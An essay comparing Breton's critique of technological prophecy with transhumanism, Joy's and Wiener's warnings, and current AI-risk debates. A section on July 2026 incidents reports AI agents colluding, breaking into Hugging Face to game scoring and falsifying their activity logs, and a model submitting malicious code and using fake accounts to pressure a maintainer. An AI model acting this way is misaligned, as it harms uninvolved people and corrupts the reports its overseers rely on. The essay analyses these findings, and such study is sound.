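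James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh gave a transhumanist reply in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They were still disputing the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The charge of conspiracy theory goes too far, since Gebru and Torres mostly point to writings, memberships and donations that anyone can look up. But Hughes fits their critique poorly, because he has long defended a democratic transhumanism in which public institutions make enhancement safe and available to everybody. He does not fit Breton's account, in which faith in technology excuses people from political change, because he wants more politics as well as new technology.

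### A critique without believers

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how technologies spread, so they do not need to settle who believes what. They divide technical progress into stages that move at different speeds: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations slowly restructure around them. Electric power is their best-known example. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory floor so that each machine could have its own motor, which took around forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful.

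"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the Internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Its position is close to the conditional optimism that Breton sympathised with. The paper also raises concerns about policies based on fear of superintelligence. For example, a government may restrict powerful models to a few companies, which concentrates power and leaves everyone else less able to cope when something goes wrong.

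This argument can be tested against events, which is an advantage over Breton's. It would fail if AI sped up the slow stages by writing the software and helping to reorganise the work, which is help that factory owners never got from their motors. But it doesn't address Breton's main worry, because a technology that takes forty years to spread can change how people talk to each other as thoroughly as one that takes five.

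### Speech, work and ownership

Breton's critique centres on speech and the social bond, the ties of meeting, obligation and shared decision that hold a society together, which are marginal in most of the other critiques. Recent French work comes closest to him on speech, though apparently without drawing on him. Alombert's essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025) starts from what the philosopher Gilbert Simondon called the "mythical representation of the robot", in which people imagine the machine as a double of man, with a soul and a separate existence, and forget that they design, build and use it. This is very close to Breton's Golem. Alombert also cites the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who complained in 1980 that advertising had taken over scientists' models of the brain, and that this hid the people who make decisions behind the anonymity of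 the machine.

She then turns to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king warns the inventor of writing that people who rely on written texts will stop using their own memory. Alombert argues that language models move expression outside the person, as writing did with memory. To express yourself, you draw on what you have lived through and imagine somebody you are addressing, and people who hand this over to a machine may lose the ability to do it. The opponents whom Breton's Solarians could switch off were real people, whereas a reader of generated text may be looking at an argument that nobody holds.

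Alombert overstates one step of her argument when she says that language models systematically eliminate anything new because they choose probable words. A word that is probable after an unusual beginning can itself be unusual, and developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions, including ones that no one has written down. Her worry about people losing the habit of expression does not depend on this claim.

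Alombert and Breton would also disagree about rhetoric. She sides with Plato against the sophists, who sold persuasive speeches without caring whether they were true, and prefers Wikipedia, where contributors discuss and certify one another's texts. Breton wanted to protect argument among citizens who have only opinions to go on. Wikipedia's editors can't settle questions that depend on opinion, such as whether a tax is fair, although they can settle what a reliable source says about the tax.

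The sociologist Dominique Boullier is closer to Breton on judgment. Marshall's review *La domination par l'IA* (September 2026) presents Boullier's book *Déshumanités numériques* (2025), in which platforms capture people's attention to sell it and reduce states to their vassals. Generative AI then offers plausible answers in place of established knowledge. Boullier thinks people learn to judge by exploring and getting lost, and stop doing so when an answer is always ready. In his account, judgment weakens because companies profit from users who do not stop to think, whereas the Solarians had little to decide.

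This gives Boullier something to regulate. He would ban automatic scrolling, slow down the sharing of posts, and make platforms legally responsible as publishers, which is much more definite than Breton's advice to secularise one's judgment. Marshall has doubts about some of this, because Boullier asks users to control themselves while saying that the platforms are built to prevent it, and he often holds up Wikipedia as a model for companies with quite different incentives. She adds that an AI summary, once checked, may be more moderate than a partisan YouTube channel. She also finds his outlook too classical, a criticism that applies to Breton as well. Boullier asks what people lose to machines they can still understand, while newer systems plan and act in ways that people may be unable to follow.

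Breton has much less to offer on work, ownership, data and race. Lafontaine noticed the question of work in 2002. Teilhard had thought it vain to protest against unemployment caused by machines, and half a century later Quéau wondered why people complained that robots were freeing them from servitude. Neither explained how people would earn a living without those jobs. Gebru and Torres discuss the exploitation of workers behind AI products and the environmental damage from large models, which falls hardest on marginalised groups. Alombert objects that a private company owns ChatGPT and built it from private data and a culture that everybody made. The promoters Breton criticised were offering a vision of society, so he could challenge it without asking who owned the networks. It is harder to leave ownership out of a critique of companies that own the model and collect what people type into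 it.

Race raises the more uncomfortable question of whether Breton's "man" includes everyone. *Whose Safety?* draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that utopias promising to liberate all of humanity rest on an idea of "Man" that leaves out Black and marginalised people. By Breton's own account, the interior he says "man" is losing has a European history, and people elsewhere may picture themselves differently and have other things to lose.

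### Is improving the body contempt for it?

Transhumanists answer the charge that they despise the body by saying they want it to live longer, with better health and sharper senses. Using medical technology to support the body does not show contempt for it. Brennan gives everyday examples of such technology in reply to Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. Some people need ventilators to breathe, premature babies need intensive care, and Brennan takes a daily pill, at pennies a dose, for a disease that would otherwise make life unlivable.

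The answer is weaker for Moravec, who imagined copying the mind into a machine and discarding the body, though even his motive could be fear of death. To support the charge, a critic has to show that someone thinks the body does not matter, which is different from wanting to change it. Breton objected more to the loss of physical presence than to enhancement, and a person with an artificial heart can still meet others face to face.

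Pope Leo XIV makes a different objection in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). He describes transhumanism as the use of biomedicine, devices and algorithms to increase human performance, and posthumanism as a further step, towards a hybrid of humans, machines and the environment. According to National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Leo begins from the claim that limits are essential to who we are. National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* reports that he also insists on the unity of body, mind and spirit, and writes that accepting our finitude "opens us to recognizing the face of God and others".

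Leo's worries about virtual life are similar to Breton's, although Breton attacked a new religion in the name of humanism and Leo defends the human person from within an old one. Leo also explains why bodily presence matters, which Breton never did. He thinks vulnerable people need one another and see this need in each other, which an unbeliever can also accept.

This argument gives us no way to decide which limits to keep. Suffering makes some people more open to others, but it also isolates people, and no one leaves an illness untreated because it might bring people closer together. It is also hard to draw the line at enhancement, since a vaccine gives healthy people defences they did not have before.

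## Does the critique count against arguments that AI is dangerous?

Breton discussed one such argument in *Le culte de l'Internet*. In April 2000, the year the book came out, *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, on the danger that new technologies might wipe out humanity. Besnier cites page 124 of the book for Breton's discussion of Joy. He describes Joy as confessing "metaphysical and moral" fears and compares him to Jacques Testart, the French biologist who is known as the father of the test-tube baby Amandine and who called for a moratorium on research into assisted reproduction.

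Breton does not appear to have written about the chatbots and agents that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so anyone who uses his critique against current warnings about AI is drawing their own inference.

### What Joy was afraid of

"Metaphysical" is an odd word for most of Joy's argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, which is mainly about things that copy themselves. He feared that an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot that can build more of its own kind might multiply until nobody could stop it, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group could misuse them.

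He also took seriously a slower way of losing control, which he found in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. In this scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better. Eventually society becomes so complicated that people can't run it without the machines, and switching them off would amount to suicide. People could lose control this way without deliberately handing over power or having the machines seize it.

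Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons built on that decision. He admitted that inspectors would have a much harder job with technologies that companies were developing for profit.

Some of this supports Breton. His article on Asimov calls science fiction a guide to action for the people who build computers, and Joy recalls growing up on Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek*. Joy (2000) published a version of his warning in the French newspaper *Libération* that August. It opens with a forecast that any of the promoters Breton quoted could have made: information technology would change the next fifty years more than anything known until then.

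But a technological prophecy, in the relevant sense, is a claim about what a technology will do whatever people decide. Joy wrote that we were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he also wrote that it was not too late to change course, and he described how. Like Breton, he disliked the utopia being promised, in his case Kurzweil's near immortality through robotics, and asked his readers to choose a better one.

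### The argument from prophecy

*Don't Count Society Out*, by Brown and Duguid (2001), two American writers on technology and organisations, came closest to a Breton-style reply. It argued that Joy's gloom and the euphoria *Wired* had printed for years rested on the same mistake of predicting the future from the technology alone, leaving out governments, courts, markets and protesters. Their favourite example was R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 promised household uranium, family rockets and a society without classes. In 1974, experts still expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until regulators, farmers and shoppers in several countries turned against them.

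More recent French writers have applied this kind of reading to current AI. Alombert's essay in *La Vie des idées* (2025) treats the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others warned about "digital minds", as part of a mythology that goes back to Kurzweil. In his survey *La technologie, nouvel horizon du sacré* (2024), the anthropologist Obadia finds that ChatGPT inspires both hope of a radiant future and collective fear. He traces the fear of rebellious machines from the creatures of the Greek god Hephaestus through the Golem to the *Terminator* films.

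None of these writers states the full argument against AI risk, but a reader could assemble it from their work. The argument would be that warnings of AI catastrophe have the form of prophecy, that people believe prophecies whatever the evidence, and that the warnings therefore deserve little weight.

The resemblance in form is real but easy to exaggerate. Obadia himself asks whether scholars find religion in transhumanism only because they already had the category in mind. His one literal case is the church of artificial intelligence that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, announced in 2017 on the premise that machines would surpass us and become the planet's new masters. It dissolved in 2021 and started again in 2023. But Levandowski wanted people to get along with the new masters, while most people who warn about AI want to prevent machines from becoming masters at all.

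The claim that prophets ignore evidence fits only some people. Joy raised the dangers of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, in 1989. He lost interest when physicists persuaded him that it might not work, and became alarmed again in 1999 when another physicist told him that molecular electronics was now practical. He changed his mind as he learned more, but that did not make him a good forecaster. He thought machines that assemble things molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years, but none existed by the end of 2020.

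### What a prophet's word is worth

Suppose the argument is right about someone, and that person would warn of catastrophe whether or not AI were dangerous. The warning may still be true, but it is not evidence of danger. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far this point extends.

If you initially put the chance of a real danger at 10%, then out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The prophet warns with 90% probability in both kinds, so you would hear the warning in 90 dangerous worlds and 810 safe ones. Of the 900 worlds with a warning, 90 are dangerous, so hearing the warning leaves your estimate at 10%.

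Suppose an outside test shows trouble in 60% of the 100 dangerous worlds and 20% of the 900 safe ones. That makes 60 dangerous worlds and 180 safe ones, so when the test shows trouble, the chance of danger is 60 out of 240, or 25%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters. A test that showed trouble 30% and 10% of the time would also give 25%, because it too is three times as likely to show trouble if the danger is real.

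A prophet who would warn of catastrophe whether or not AI is dangerous gives us no evidence either way, so an estimate of 10% should stay at 10%. Lowering it to 1% because the warning sounds apocalyptic would make sense only if prophets warned more often when there was nothing to fear. Likewise, a company's claim that its product is safe is not evidence if the company would make it regardless. Most people's warnings, though, depend at least partly on the danger. A warning from someone who would give it 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 45% of the time if it were safe should raise the estimate from 10% to about 18%.

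So even if the argument from prophecy succeeds completely, it removes only one kind of evidence, and the question then depends on what other evidence there is.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Breton presents Wiener as the founder of the communication utopia, but Wiener also gave the worry about AI its modern form. Others had already imagined machines taking over, but Wiener explained how it could happen without malice in the machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed out that a draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it. A machine that learns, he argued, may find strategies its makers did not foresee and may carry them out too fast for anyone to interfere. He concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

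His example was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the games don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

If people distrust the promises of computing because they come from Wiener, they should also distrust his 1960 warning. Anyone who admires the warning has to explain why his other ideas should count against the Internet. It is simpler to judge the warning without considering his authority. The warning includes claims about how machines behave when they pursue a score, and people can now check some of those claims.

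### The incidents of July 2026

That month OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI to find out why, and describe their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

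OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that this was outside their assignment and did it anyway. Some also worked on altering the records of their own activity, and roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

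Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that artificial life would remain more a metaphor than a threat at least until machines could, among themselves, enter a debate, design a lab or reach an agreement. In July 2026 one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, other agents passed parts of them on, and the group developed conventions such as "veto" and "stop" to coordinate the work. Brown and Duguid's list also included holding a constitutional convention, which is still far beyond what these agents did.

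The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had acted against real people uninvolved in the test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

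The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated settings and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in this one.

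This evidence strongly supports Wiener's mechanism. Agents pursued a score past the limits their operators had intended, which we would expect much more often if developers cannot reliably control such systems than if they can. Unlike a prophet's warnings, which come every time, the tests could also have come out the other way, and Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of the 43 runs.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of catastrophe. People detected and stopped both. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the rate of trouble in its runs cannot be applied to ordinary use. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing grade, and nothing in the findings suggests a plan to take over anything larger. Even if AI is a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, we would expect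 some alarming accidents while people learn to handle it. An argument from these incidents to a permanent loss of human control needs further premises about how capable agents will become and whether safeguards will keep up.

The investigators had reasons to be biased, mostly toward caution. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their editing. Their reliance on AI agents to read much of the material is a more serious weakness, since they call those agents "often-unreliable".

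People outside the AI companies have drawn strong conclusions too. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from a Washington policy institute, calls the Hugging Face attack a shift "from theory to reality". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last we get. A reader commenting on that post gives a plainer explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. That behavior is almost exactly what Wiener feared, though the comment may be meant to reassure people.

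### Discounting the enthusiasts

Breton's suspicion of people with something to sell suggests, as a rule of thumb, that AI will progress more slowly than its promoters say. Recent forecasts offer a test of this rule. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

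The promoters did exaggerate, but anyone who corrected for it by siding with the superforecasters ended up further from the truth. Todd expected faster progress than most, and his forecast was still too low. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

Brown and Duguid have the same problem. They mocked the "forever-just-around-the-next-corner" arrival of machines that handle ordinary language, and thought computer science was almost as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. They were wrong about this, although they used the same reasoning about Langer's rockets and were right. Past failed predictions are a reason to ask for evidence about each technology, but they can't replace that evidence.

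Todd's results cover a short period and concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. People who predicted both correctly may still be wrong about catastrophe, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

### Machines that argue

Breton's account of speech applies to present AI better than the argument from prophecy does, though not quite in its original form. He feared that debate would decline on the networks because people could switch their opponents off. Now the opponent may be a machine that argues very well. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

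Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that hidden persuasion by a chatbot changed opinions much less than open persuasion did (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). In their study of 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade users moved it by 21 points.

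This is a problem for the view that people absorb an ideology from their machines without noticing. Part of the difference may be due to exposure, because a covert chatbot has few chances to influence a user who seldom mentions economic policy. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a slow influence on many subjects at once could work differently. Still, open argument had the larger effect, and it is the kind of speech Breton wanted to protect.

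Breton would still have had reason to worry. In a debate between citizens, each side can be persuaded and has to live with the result. A chatbot doesn't have to live with the result, and whoever runs it can hold the same conversation with millions of people. The experiments measured how far people's views moved, not whether they judged well. A 21-point shift is welcome if people weighed sound arguments, but worrying if the chatbot was simply better at talking.

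### Asking for a law

Breton complained that people who expect technology to transform society stop trying to transform it through politics. But some of those who now warn about AI want substantial political action. Joy already wanted treaties and inspections, so it is a little unfair of Brown and Duguid to single out refusal by individual scientists as an example of the weak solutions in the debate.

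Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law that would require the leading AI developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". This means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

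Breton's claim does not fit this case well. Al Gore expected the network to promote democracy, whereas Amodei is asking a legislature to restrain his own industry. One could reply that Amodei's appeal is political in appearance only if the experts who describe the danger also choose the remedy and leave the public to approve it. Breton's advice to separate the useful from the just helps here. Evaluators can find out whether a model can break into a company's systems, but citizens should decide how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of waiting.

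Sacks's charge also needs an answer, because Anthropic sells the technology it warns about and gains from being thought both powerful and responsible. By the earlier arithmetic, this is a reason to give Amodei's testimony less weight as evidence of danger, but it does not settle whether the law is good. Brown and Duguid warned that exaggerated threats also do harm, and cited Malthus, whose forecasts of overpopulation helped to justify the harsh English Poor Laws. A legislature can check each clause for that kind of harm. Compulsory paperwork might well favour a company that can afford a large legal department, but a waiting period after each much stronger model would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic.
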